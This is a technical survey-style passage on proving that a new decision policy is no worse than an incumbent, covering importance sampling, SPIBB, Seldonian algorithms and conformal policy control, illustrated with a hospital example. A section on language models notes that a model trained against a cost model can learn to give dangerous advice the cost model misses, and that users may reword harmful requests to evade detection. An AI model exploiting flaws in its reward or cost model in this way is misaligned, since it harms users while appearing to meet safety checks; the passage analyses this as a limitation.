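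Even with a perfect model, the hospital's standard error would be 4.1 points, because the model cannot predict which individual patients will have a successful outcome and the weights multiply this uncertainty. The formula in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* shows that this is the lower limit for large samples unless the analyst assumes a particular form for the outcomes. *From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) makes the related criticism that doubly robust estimation does not directly address the variance caused by the weights. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) shows that this variance may become extremely large when the incumbent rarely took the actions that the candidate prefers.

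The choice of method can still decide the outcome. Here are the 95% lower bounds from the original 1,000 records:

| Method | Lower bound for the candidate |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling, Hoeffding | 34% |
| Importance sampling, empirical Bernstein | 42% |
| Importance sampling, normal approximation | 57% |
| Doubly robust, normal approximation | 62% |

If the incumbent is known from long experience to succeed 61% of the time and the margin is zero, the candidate passes only under the last method. The hospital must choose its method before seeing these results, since trying all four and keeping the highest bound would be another form of repeated testing.

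In the mountain-car problem, Jiang and Li found that the doubly robust method accepted good policies more readily than importance sampling did. To check whether this made the method less safe, they trained policies to perform as badly as possible. With 5,000 runs, the doubly robust method was at least as safe as importance sampling. This is a better test of safety than one where most candidates are good. However, their program chose the highest bound among 40 combinations of data split and mixture, so the confidence level for a single bound did not apply to the final choice.

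In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas and Brunskill (2016) combined doubly robust estimation with self-normalised weights. They then blended this estimate with a model's predictions, choosing the blend that minimised the expected squared error. The error was often orders of magnitude smaller than with earlier methods. However, a small average error does not by itself limit how often a bad policy passes the test.

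### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Doubly robust estimation is still a common choice. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) favours it over other standard estimators for its balance between bias and variance. Much recent work is on making better use of the predictions or tightening the bounds.

*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) trains a generative model to simulate runs under the candidate policy, then uses real records to correct the simulated results. The paper tests this method on inventory management, sepsis treatment, a running robot and hospital records of potassium treatment. The method's 95% intervals contained the true value in 96% to 98% of 25 or 50 repetitions. In the sepsis problem, adding simulated runs to importance sampling without the correction gave an interval that was only 0.008 wide and missed the true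 value. An ordinary doubly robust estimator failed in the robot problem, where a poor model made its interval more than 10³¹ wide.

The corrected method produced a sepsis interval 1.19 wide, compared with 1.48 for bootstrapped importance sampling. It did not narrow the interval for the robot or the hospital records, where the generative model was poor or the simulated runs varied too little. Mandyam and colleagues suggest calculating both intervals and using the narrower one, but leave a rigorous way of choosing between them to future work. Until one exists, an organisation that needs a guarantee should choose the method in advance, because an interval may be narrow only by chance.

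For single decisions, *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) derives bounds from an imaginary betting game. To test whether a candidate's performance is above 61%, a gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each record in turn, at odds that would be fair if the performance were exactly 61%. If the performance were 61% or lower, the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so reaching 20 dollars is enough evidence to reject that possibility with δ = 0.05. The paper also proves limits on how wide the resulting intervals can be.

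The hospital can also estimate the difference between the two policies directly, without a separate figure for the incumbent. Each record's weight is then the candidate's probability of choosing the recorded action minus the incumbent's, divided by that action's probability in the logged data. The weight is −8/9 for A and 8 for B. With a doubly robust correction and a normal approximation, the estimated improvement is 8 points, with a 95% lower bound of 1.6. The candidate passes even if the hospital does not know the incumbent's exact success rate.

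*Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) applies this idea to experiments that run both policies side by side. When both policies would take the same action, the outcome adds noise but no information about which is better, so the method gives it less weight. If the hospital tried each policy on 500 patients, the method would reduce the standard error of the difference from 3.0 points to 2.4. The experiment would give a more precise estimate than the old records, but the candidate would already be deciding the treatment of half the patients.

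## Keeping the incumbent's choice where data are thin

Under the safety tests described so far, either the whole candidate replaces the incumbent or nothing changes. This wastes evidence when a system makes many kinds of decision. A hospital might have thousands of records for a common condition and five for a rare one. It could change how it treats the common condition and keep its current treatment for the rare one.

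Methods that build such candidates usually start by estimating a model of the environment from the records. For each situation (a *state*) and each action, the model contains an average reward and the probability of each possible next state. Many other environments are also plausible because their probabilities are close enough to these estimates. Analysts make the set of plausible environments large enough to contain the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, and the set shrinks as more records are added.

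### The largest guaranteed gain

Petrik and colleagues search for the policy whose gain over the incumbent is largest in the worst plausible environment:

maximise over policies: the minimum, over plausible environments, of ρ(policy) − ρ(incumbent)

The incumbent's gain over itself is always zero, so the best policy's guaranteed gain cannot be negative.

The formula evaluates both policies in the same environment. Suppose both pass through a stage worth either −10 or +10, and nobody knows which. The candidate earns one extra point beforehand. Its total is −9 or 11, while the incumbent's is −10 or 10, so the candidate is one point better either way. A test that compares the candidate's worst case with the incumbent's best case would reject the candidate because −9 is less than 10, and would reject even an exact copy of the incumbent because −10 is less than 10.

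The best policy may have to choose at random. In another of the paper's examples, one action gains a point in the first plausible environment and nothing in the second, while another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing each half the time guarantees an average gain of half a point.

Finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently as the problem grows. Even finding the worst case for a single fixed candidate is NP-hard. A program evaluating one policy alone can find the worst environment one state at a time, by choosing the plausible probabilities that lead to the least valuable next states. When it compares a candidate with the incumbent, the same probabilities affect both scores. A change that hurts the candidate may hurt the incumbent more, depending on what happens in other states, so the program can't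 treat each state separately. Petrik and colleagues proved that finding the best policy is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be true, a standard hard problem.

The problem becomes manageable if the outcomes of the incumbent's own actions are known exactly. The incumbent's score is then the same in every plausible environment, and only the candidate's score varies. Petrik and colleagues therefore proposed an approximate algorithm that treats those outcomes as known, reasoning that the incumbent usually has plenty of records of its own actions. In a simulation of trading energy with a battery, the algorithm gave the best results in most cases, though the results were averages of only five runs.

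Laroche and colleagues object that this approximation has no proof of safety. It also fails if the incumbent takes each action at least occasionally, because the algorithm then treats every outcome as known.

### SPIBB, step by step

Laroche and colleagues' own method is *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping*, or SPIBB. It avoids the hard search by using a simple rule about which choices may change:

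1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the records.
2. Choose a threshold. For every pair below it, copy the incumbent's probability of taking that action in that state.
3. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that reach the threshold.
4. Recalculate the values under the new policy, and repeat step 3 until the policy stops changing.

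*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) gives an example of step 3 for a state with four actions. The last column shows a looser variant, which can lower the probability of an action with little data but cannot raise it.

| Action | Estimated value | Enough records? | Incumbent | SPIBB | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 10% | 10% | 0% |
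| 2 | 2 | Yes | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | No | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Action 4 looks best, but there are too few records to trust its estimate, so both versions leave it at 20%. An action that the incumbent never takes stays at zero.

SPIBB has a theorem behind it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy it returns is worse than the incumbent by no more than

ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) × √((2/N) × ln(2SA2^S/δ)) − estimated gain

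Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and N is the threshold. V is the largest possible absolute value of a return. The discount factor γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. The estimated gain is the new policy's advantage over the incumbent in the model. Raising N strengthens the guarantee but lets SPIBB change fewer choices. The looser variant has no such theorem.

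### Eight million visits, or ten

An older result, which Laroche and colleagues take from Petrik and colleagues' work, covers the case where every pair has plenty of records. A program can then ignore the incumbent and simply choose the best policy in the model. With probability at least 1 − δ, this policy is no more than ζ worse than the incumbent if every pair has at least this many visits:

N = 8V²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2SA2^S/δ)

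Consider a small grid with 25 states and 4 actions. Let γ = 0.95, V = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

- The fraction is 8/(0.01 × 0.0025) = 320,000.
- The logarithm is ln(200 × 2^25/0.05), or about 25.6.
- Their product is about 8.2 million visits per pair.

The grid has 100 pairs, so the records must contain at least 820 million decisions, even if the incumbent spreads them evenly. If the incumbent takes one action only 1% of the time in some state, the records must include about 820 million visits to that state alone.

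Demanding more confidence by lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 increases the amount of data required by only 6%. Halving the margin quadruples it, and raising the discount factor to 0.99, which gives the distant future more weight, multiplies it by 25.

SPIBB needs even more visits than this, but only for the pairs it changes. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) rearranged its theorem to find the threshold that ensures a given margin before anyone knows the estimated gain. That threshold is four times the older figure, or 32.8 million visits in the grid.

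Nadjahi and colleagues set SPIBB's threshold at 10 in their experiments because, of the several values they tried, it offered the best compromise between average performance and safety. For their 50-state test environments, the older formula gives a threshold of about 14 million with the same margin, discount factor and error rate.

With a threshold of 10, the theorem gives no useful guarantee in the 25-state grid. It allows a loss of about 181 before subtracting the estimated gain, but all returns lie between −1 and 1, so no policy can be more than 2 points worse than another. Ignoring the estimated gain, the threshold would have to exceed about 82,000 for the allowed loss to fall below 2.

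### What the benchmarks show

SPIBB nevertheless did well in experiments with small thresholds. In each of 100,000 runs, Laroche and colleagues generated a set of records, trained a policy with each method and calculated each policy's true performance. They reported the average over all runs and over the worst 1%.

The first environment was a 25-state grid in which moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. The incumbent scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Choosing the best policy in the model, with no protection, improved on the incumbent on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies. This could happen even with large data sets, because the incumbent took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice, and a lucky outcome could make a bad action look excellent. SPIBB stayed above the incumbent even in the worst 1% of runs, except for slight shortfalls when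 the threshold was low and the records covered only 10 runs. The looser variant did even better, although it has no guarantee.

Two of the rival methods came from Petrik and colleagues' paper. One maximises performance in the worst plausible environment, and its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, without pursuing the goal. The other subtracts a penalty for rarely recorded actions. Its average performance was good when the penalty was set just right, but some of its policies were disastrous when data were scarce. Both methods include a safety test for deciding whether to use the new policy. In these experiments the new policies always failed the test, so both methods, used as intended, would have kept the incumbent every time. Laroche and colleagues reported the rejected policies' performance anyway.

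They also included the 2015 method of Thomas and colleagues, which tests a candidate on held-back records. They tried several settings and reported the one that performed best, an error rate of 0.9, which means the method's guarantee allows it to approve a bad policy up to 90% of the time. The comparison therefore shows which methods tend to produce good policies but gives little evidence about which can prove that a policy is good.

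SPIBB's advantage also depended on how good the incumbent was. In randomly generated environments with a very good incumbent, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. With a poor incumbent, they were too cautious when data were scarce, and the unprotected method performed better on average and was safer.

These experiments are good evidence that copying the incumbent prevents a common kind of failure. They do not establish a 95% confidence level for a new environment, because the theorem's conditions for a useful guarantee were not met. The researchers could also see each policy's true performance when choosing a threshold, which a hospital with one set of records cannot do. The hospital could still use SPIBB to propose a candidate policy, then run a safety test on held-back records. The test's guarantee would hold however the hospital chose that threshold.

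### Getting more from the same records

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt, so a pair with nine records is frozen until a tenth allows it to change completely. Nadjahi and colleagues replaced the threshold with an error budget for each state. Raising or lowering an action's probability uses up some of the budget, and the same change uses more when the action has fewer records. The error shrinks with the square root of the count, so changing the probability of an action with 4 records uses five times as much of the budget as the same change to one with 100.

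This softer method beat SPIBB on average performance and safety in environments with a strong incumbent, but its guarantees are less convincing. One covers only policies that pass an additional check in the model, and it allows a loss of 40 points with the budget of 2 used in the main comparison, a discount factor of 0.95 and V = 1. The more general guarantee depends on an assumption that Wienhöft and colleagues say rarely holds.

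Wienhöft and colleagues instead derived a tighter bound. The term 2^S is in the formula because an action might lead to any of the S states. They replaced each move with a chain of two-way steps, in which the system goes either to state 1 or onwards, then either to state 2 or onwards, and so on. This leaves every policy's performance unchanged, but each step has only two outcomes, which are easier to estimate. The logarithm becomes ln(8S²A²/δ), so the requirement grows much more slowly as states are added. It falls from 32.8 million to 18.3 million visits in the 25-state grid, and from 101 million to 22 million with 100 states. A second version of the bound reduces it further, but Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that the counts are still infeasible.

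Their experiments therefore used small thresholds too. They matched a SPIBB threshold with the lower threshold that allowed the same loss under the new bounds. In the grid, the tightest version began to improve on the incumbent with about half as much data. But if the original guarantee was empty, the matched one was too. A threshold of 10 under the old bound corresponds to about 6 under the first new one, and both allow a loss of about 181 points.

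Knowledge about the environment can reduce the data needed much further. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) considers cases where several state-action pairs share the same unknown probabilities. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping might be the same on every square, so 10 records from each of 20 squares provide 200 records for estimating it. The user has to know that the probabilities are equal, but not their values. The method can also discard an action without any data if its best possible result is worse than what another action guarantees.

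In tests with 1,024 repetitions per environment, these techniques cut the data needed by a factor of 100 or more in several benchmarks. Pooling also spreads mistakes, because one bad estimate affects every pair that shares it. Some of the worst runs did worse than the incumbent, and by a larger amount than with ordinary SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues note that all these losses were within the allowed margin, but in their taxi-driving benchmark that margin was about 2,895 points. When the discount factor is 0.9 or more, the formula with their thresholds of 200 and 1,000 gives a margin larger than any possible loss.

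### When the incumbent is unsafe

Galesloot and colleagues point out that SPIBB assumes the incumbent is safe. They add a *shield*, which removes dangerous actions from both the incumbent and the new policy.

The user specifies which states are unsafe, which are targets and which moves between states are possible. The method uses the records to calculate a range for the probability of each move. For each action, it then calculates the worst-case probability of entering an unsafe state before reaching a target, or of never reaching one. If this probability is too high, the shield blocks the action and divides the incumbent's probability of choosing it equally among the permitted actions. SPIBB then improves the shielded incumbent.

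Galesloot and colleagues ran each of four benchmarks 1,000 times, with thresholds between 3 and 7. Shielding generally improved both average and worst-case results when data were scarce. The largest benchmark was a maze based on Pac-Man, with about 118,000 states. There, the worst 1% of runs with a shield did better than the average run without one.

With only three records of an action, the range for each move is so wide that it excludes almost nothing. Much of the shield's early benefit must therefore come from the unsafe states and the map of possible moves that the user supplied. The shield also means that SPIBB's guarantee now applies relative to the shielded incumbent, which may earn less than the original if blocking risky actions also blocks profitable ones. An organisation that wants both safety and no loss of performance would still have to compare the result with the original incumbent.

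### Limiting how far a new policy can depart

Counting state-action pairs doesn't work for a language model, because the same prompt rarely appears twice. Conformal Policy Control (Prinster et al.) instead limits the ratio of the new policy's probability of an action to the old policy's.

For each action, the method takes the smaller of the candidate's probability and a cap times the incumbent's probability. It then rescales the results to add up to 100%. In the hospital from earlier sections, the incumbent gives treatment B to 10% of patients and the candidate gives it to 90%. With a cap of 3, treatment A keeps the candidate's probability of 10%, while B's falls from 90% to 3 × 10% = 30%. After rescaling, A has 25% and B has 75%.

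| Cap | Share of patients given B |
|---|---|
| 1/9 | 10% (same as the incumbent) |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% (same as the candidate) |

To choose the cap, the user defines a loss, such as 1 for a failed treatment and 0 for a success, and a tolerance α for the average loss. The method starts with the lowest cap and raises it step by step. At each level, it uses importance weights to estimate the average loss from the old records plus one imaginary case with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight. It stops when the estimate exceeds α and uses the previous cap.

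Suppose the hospital sets α at 41%, two points above the incumbent's failure rate. In its 1,000 records, 360 of the 900 patients given A and 30 of the 100 given B had unsuccessful treatment. With a cap of 9, the weights are 1/9 for A and 9 for B, so the estimate is

(360 × 1/9 + 30 × 9 + 9)/(900 × 1/9 + 100 × 9 + 9) = 319/1,009 = 31.6%

The lower caps also pass, so the hospital can use the full candidate. With the same records, the hospital would have rejected it under three of the four lower confidence bounds calculated earlier.

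Conformal Policy Control is more permissive because it gives a different guarantee. It limits the *expected* loss, averaged over all the sets of records the hospital might have collected. Some of those sets could lead to a policy whose true loss is above α, and no δ limits how often this happens. Even the average can exceed α slightly:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures the relative change in the chosen cap when one record is replaced. If ε is 0.01, the hospital's limit rises from 41% to about 41.6%. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are usually too hard to compute, so the method approximates them in practice.

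The tolerance α is an absolute level, and the theorem assumes that the first policy already meets it. If the incumbent failed only 20% of the time, a tolerance of 41% could allow a policy that failed twice as often. To compare new policies with the incumbent, the hospital has to set α just above the incumbent's failure rate. The mix of patients must also stay the same, or the hospital may have to recalibrate.

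Prinster and colleagues report three main experiments. The first used medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old language model, and divided them into separate claims. The method removed claims with low confidence scores and kept the proportion of false claims among the rest at or below each target. It retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives did. This experiment tested the underlying statistical method, with a threshold on confidence scores instead of a cap on probability ratios.

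In the second experiment, which did use the cap, a program chose which examples to learn from in three data sets, on robot arms, aerofoil noise and healthcare use. It favoured examples for which its predictions were uncertain, and these were also more likely to violate an artificial constraint the researchers had added. The method kept violations at the 20% target while the program's predictions improved. In some cases the predictions were better than without the cap, possibly because the program chose fewer unusable examples.

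In the third, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic problem designed to resemble the engineering of biological molecules. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon violated the constraints. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final results than no control. Such a high tolerance makes sense when a failed proposal wastes only one evaluation, but a hospital could not accept it for patients.

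## Guarantees against harms that the user defines

The basic rule protects only the average return, and a candidate can raise that average while making a particular harm more common. The Seldonian framework, from Thomas and colleagues' 2019 *Science* paper, lets the user define the harm and limits the probability that the algorithm returns a solution that causes too much of it.

### A harm measure and an error rate

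The user supplies an error rate δ and a measure g, which gives every possible solution a number. A solution is unacceptable if its g is above zero. The algorithm must satisfy

Pr( g(returned solution) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

The solution may be a policy or a predictive model. As in the basic rule, the data are random. A user can list several harms, each with its own g and δ, though the error rates can add up, as they do when testing several candidates.

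To compare the candidate with the incumbent, a user can define g as the candidate's average harm minus the incumbent's. If "harm" means a low return, this is the basic rule with a margin of zero. Thomas and colleagues therefore describe the earlier methods for safe policy improvement as Seldonian algorithms that allow only one definition of harm.

With any other definition, the guarantee covers only g, not the overall score. The algorithm still tries to make that score as high as possible, but a user who wants guarantees for both has to list both.

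A more familiar approach is to subtract a penalty for harm from the score. Thomas and colleagues object that users cannot easily know how large the penalty should be. In their example, a company predicts job applicants' aptitude from the quality of their résumés. One group of applicants has an average aptitude of 1 and the other −1, and each résumé score is the applicant's true aptitude plus random noise. The best-fitting line predicts an aptitude of two-thirds of the résumé score. It therefore underrates the first group by 0.33 on average and overrates the second by the same amount, a gap of 0.67 that would remain even with unlimited data.

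Reducing the average gap to 0.1 required a penalty weight of about 4.9. The researchers found that figure by simulating far more data than a real company would have. Choosing 0.1 as the largest acceptable gap requires no such analysis, because the gap is in the same units as the predictions.

To guarantee this limit, an algorithm that used Hoeffding's inequality needed data from about 300,000 applicants before it returned a solution more often than not, while one that used a t-test needed about 10,000. The second algorithm is *quasi-Seldonian*, meaning that its guarantee relies on reasonable but false assumptions, in this case that an average is exactly normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues warn researchers against calling such an algorithm Seldonian by assuming that real problems satisfy the condition.

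### Insulin and low blood sugar

The reinforcement learning experiment in the 2019 paper compares each candidate with an incumbent. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, which damages their health over time, while too much can make it low enough to cause confusion, coma or death. A simple calculator recommends the dose:

dose = (current blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR

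A physician sets CF and CR for each patient. If blood sugar is already on target, a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate requires 6 units of insulin when CR is 10 and about 7.1 units when CR is 8.5.

The researchers used a detailed simulator of a patient's metabolism. Their imaginary physician specified a range for each setting, and the incumbent drew a new pair of values from those ranges every day, so it could choose any pair within them. The algorithm considered 27 candidates, each drawing its values from a different quarter-sized part of the same ranges.

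The return penalised every departure from the target blood sugar level, and low readings counted twice as much as high readings equally far from the target. The harm measure counted only low blood sugar, and g was the candidate's average harm minus the incumbent's. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm tested all 27 candidates on the same records. It divided a δ of 0.05 among 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the incumbent, so each bound had an error rate of about 0.18%. It then chose the candidate with the highest estimated return among those that passed. The standard algorithm used the same estimates but skipped the safety test.

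| Over 200 trials | Standard algorithm | Quasi-Seldonian algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Returned a new policy | Always | Sometimes with one month of data, always with about five |
| Made low blood sugar more common | Often, when data were scarce | Never |
| Made high blood sugar more common | Often | Often |

With few records, the standard algorithm sometimes chose a policy that only appeared to have a high return, and so made low blood sugar more common even though its score penalised this. After about 75 days of data, this happened less than 5% of the time. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return new policies frequently at about the same point, so the guarantee caused little delay in this case.

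The algorithm had no failures in 200 trials, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, well within the 5% allowed. It also stayed within its limit when the researchers repeated the experiment on ten simulated adults, with 32 trials for each. But these tests used a simulator and a very simple dosing rule, and Thomas and colleagues say they did not intend either algorithm for direct clinical use.

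The increase in high blood sugar did not violate the guarantee, because the constraint did not cover it. When the researchers constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in all 32 trials, so the physician's policy would have stayed in place. They checked the 27 candidates and found that each would have either made high blood sugar more common or lowered the return. In another experiment, where the physician's initial ranges were worse, the algorithm reduced both high and low blood sugar.

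One objection is that users will fail to list some harms. Thomas and colleagues explicitly exclude "the problem of avoiding undesirable behavior that the user never considered". In their experiment, high blood sugar lowered the return, but neither the return nor the constraint included the harmful long-term effects that they say high insulin levels can have. A candidate could therefore have made those effects worse and still passed, however small δ was. Comparing overall returns also ignores anything that nobody measures.

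Keeping the new policy close to the incumbent provides some protection, even against harms that nobody listed. If each run has one decision and the new policy is never more than twice as likely as the incumbent to take any action, no harm can become more than twice as common. Prinster and colleagues limit probability ratios in this way. Doubling a serious harm could still be unacceptable.

### Grades and a fixed limit

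The limit on harm in the 2019 paper's grade experiment does not depend on an incumbent. Thomas and colleagues used the scores of 43,303 students in Brazil on nine entrance exams to predict their average grades, on a scale from 0 to 4, in the first three semesters of university. They defined harm as the gap between the mean prediction errors for men and women, and limited that gap to 0.05, with δ = 0.05.

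| Method | Size of the gap |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.28 |
| Neural network | 0.27 |
| Random forest | 0.27 |
| Linear regression with a penalty weight of 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Linear regression with a penalty weight of 1 | 0.04 |
| Three quasi-Seldonian versions | 0.01 to 0.03 |

The first three methods overrated men and underrated women. A penalty weight of 1 brought the gap below the 0.05 limit, but the researchers concluded from the spread of the results that the gap would exceed the limit more than 5% of the time with this method. The quasi-Seldonian versions reduced the gap but made slightly larger squared errors overall.

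This experiment shows that the method can work on real records, but it is weak evidence about the error rate. The researchers trained each method 43,303 times, leaving out one student each time, so any two training sets were almost identical. In a more informative follow-up, they predicted whether students would average at least 3.0, using five definitions of fairness and 250 random samples of the records at each sample size. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms violated the constraint less than 5% of the time in every case. Two other methods designed for fairness each failed under at least one definition. But with small samples, the Seldonian algorithms were sometimes less accurate or often returned no solution.

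Only the insulin constraint is a version of the rule that a new system must do no worse than the incumbent. The grade constraint is an absolute threshold, so it would let a model with a gap of 0.04 replace one with a gap of 0.01.

The difference also matters when the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", which the framework treats as acceptable by definition. That is reasonable for the insulin constraint, which the physician's policy meets automatically. But if a university got this output and kept using linear regression, the gap of 0.28 would remain, even though the algorithm's guarantee held. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the framework may not suit applications that need some other decision when no solution passes.

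### Language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* extends the framework to language models. Its constraint is also absolute. The method works as follows:

1. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and judge separately which is more helpful and which is more harmful.
2. Developers train a *reward model* to predict the judgements of helpfulness and a *cost model* to predict the judgements of harmfulness. The cost model gives each response a number, which should be higher for more harmful responses.
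3. They hold back some prompts and use the rest to train the language model for high reward. During this training, they require its average cost plus a generous allowance for uncertainty to stay below a threshold.
4. The trained model answers the held-back prompts. It passes the safety test if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is no higher than the threshold.

The upper bound comes from a t-test:

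average cost + t × s / √m

Here, s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of held-back prompts, and t depends on δ. The researchers used δ = 0.1 and, in their larger experiments, 4,000 held-back prompts, which makes t about 1.28. If the costs had a standard deviation of 5, the allowance would be 1.28 × 5 / √4,000, or about 0.10. With a threshold of zero, the model would pass if its average cost was −0.10 or lower.

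The proof assumes that the cost estimates are normally distributed. This makes the method quasi-Seldonian under the 2019 definitions, although the researchers describe its guarantee as Seldonian. The assumption matters little with thousands of prompts. The researchers also give a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality, which needs a known limit on the costs instead of a normal distribution.

Tests of the method used three small open models with between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. For the smallest, 30 trials were run with resampled training sets of 1,000 examples, and the procedure never returned a model whose average cost was above the threshold. Even if the trials were independent, this result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, just below the 10% allowed. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe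 one.

In a second experiment, the researchers set thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12 for a model with 3 billion parameters. Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a statistical guarantee, did not meet the two strictest. The researchers ran only one trial at each threshold.

They also had another language model compare responses to 100 new prompts. It rated the new method's responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases, more harmful in 29, and tied in 25. Compared with the model before this training, the new method's responses were less harmful in 85 cases and more harmful in 7. The second comparison comes closer to testing whether a replacement beats the incumbent, but the guarantee does not cover it.

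### What the cost model can miss

The guarantee limits the average score from the cost model, which may differ from the harm that people would see. Training also rewards the language model for finding responses with low scores. If the cost model mistakes some kind of dangerous advice for harmless advice, the language model can learn to give more of it and stay within the limit.

Holding back prompts does not solve this problem, because the same cost model scores the responses in training and in the safety test. The researchers also used that cost model to identify failures in the 30 trials. They note a similar danger with reward models, whose scores can rise during training while the quality of the responses falls. Developers could reduce the danger by having people judge the responses in the safety test, though that would cost more and probably mean using fewer prompts.

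There is also a problem with the threshold. The researchers trained the cost model only on comparisons, using the formula

probability that response 1 is judged more harmful = 1 / (1 + e^−(cost 1 − cost 2))

A response whose cost is 2 points higher therefore has about an 88% chance of being judged the more harmful. Because the formula depends only on the difference between costs, adding 5 to every cost would fit the human judgements equally well, but it could turn a pass into a failure. A threshold of zero therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless responses down, but the new method leaves them out.

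Comparing the new model with the incumbent would avoid this problem. If both models answered the same prompts, adding 5 to every cost would leave the difference between their averages unchanged. The constraint could then require the new model's average cost to be no higher than the incumbent's, though it would still be subject to any other mistakes in the cost model.

### When the population changes

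Like the basic rule, all these guarantees assume that future cases resemble those in the data. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) gives the example of a model trained on 2014 data for US states to predict incomes. The model could be less accurate on 2018 data, and the difference between groups in how often it predicts a high income could grow.

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial solution called Shifty. It covers changes in the proportions of different groups and does not need data from the new population. Users provide either the new proportions or a range for each (*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, 2022). The safety test then uses an upper bound on the model's unfairness in the new population.

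The same idea can apply to a comparison with an incumbent. For example, a hospital's incumbent might harm 4% of patients in each of two groups, while the candidate harms 2% of group 1 and 8% of group 2.

| Group 2's share of patients | Harmed by the incumbent | Harmed by the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 3.2% |
| 30% | 4% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 4% | 5% |

If group 2 made up 20% of patients in the old records, the candidate would pass an ordinary test with enough data. A hospital that expected group 2's share to stay between 20% and 30% could still approve the candidate, because it is less harmful than the incumbent throughout that range. If the share might reach 50%, the hospital should keep the incumbent. A real test would also have to allow for uncertainty in the harm rates.

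Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on census records and on data about university entrance exams and students' later success. They report that its models stayed fair when the proportions changed, while models from existing methods did not. Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* also lists versions for environments that keep changing and for deliberately corrupted training data.

Adjusting the proportions works only if cases within each group stay much the same. It would not help in Thomas's example of bacteria that become resistant to a drug. The researchers who extended the framework to language models identify a similar difficulty. Their guarantee does not cover changes in the prompts users send. If harmful prompts that were rare in training become common, developers could in principle adjust the proportions of different kinds of prompt. But that would not help if users reword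 harmful requests to avoid detection, because prompts of the same kind would then produce different responses from before.

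## How much data a proof needs

The hospital's eight-point improvement is easy to prove under some conditions and practically impossible under others.

### When the policies act differently

The candidate succeeds in 69% of cases and has to clear the incumbent's 61%. With a normal approximation and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is the estimate minus 1.645 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the weighted returns and n is the number of records. An average estimate clears the bar if the deduction is at most eight points, so the hospital needs

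n = (1.645 × s / 0.08)²

For the incumbent's records, s is 2.28 and n is about 2,200. For patients treated under the candidate, s is 0.46 and n is about 90. With that much data, the candidate has only an even chance of approval, because about half of all estimates fall below the average. An 80% chance requires about 5,000 records or 210 patients.

The gap widens if the incumbent rarely uses treatment B. If it gave B to 1% of patients instead of 10%, each of those patients would have a weight of 90, and the hospital would need about 19,000 records. A live trial would still need fewer than 100 patients.

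A doubly robust estimator with accurate predictions reduces the number of records needed from 2,200 to about 720. Otherwise, the hospital could collect better data by raising B's share to 30% for a while. This would lower the largest weight to 3, so about 600 new records would be enough. But it would also give B to 120 more patients than usual, while a trial of the candidate on 90 patients would give B to only 72 more.

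### Many decisions in a row

The mean squared weight shows how quickly reweighting becomes unreliable. For one decision in the hospital it is

0.9 × (1/9)² + 0.1 × 9² = 8.11

If each patient needs five independent decisions of this kind, the mean squares multiply to 8.11⁵, or about 35,000. With ten decisions, the product is about 1.2 billion.

The candidate chooses B all five times in 59% of its runs, but the incumbent does so in only one run in 100,000. Each of those rare runs has a weight of 59,049. The incumbent's most common run, A five times, has a weight of 1/59,049, so it contributes almost nothing to the estimate.

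*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves a general version of this result. Under standard technical conditions, the variance of importance sampling eventually grows at least exponentially with the number of decisions. The paper also proves that the weighted return of a single run tends to zero as the run gets longer, even though its expected value remains equal to the candidate's performance. If returns cannot be negative, a typical estimate is therefore far too low, so false refusals are more common than false approvals.

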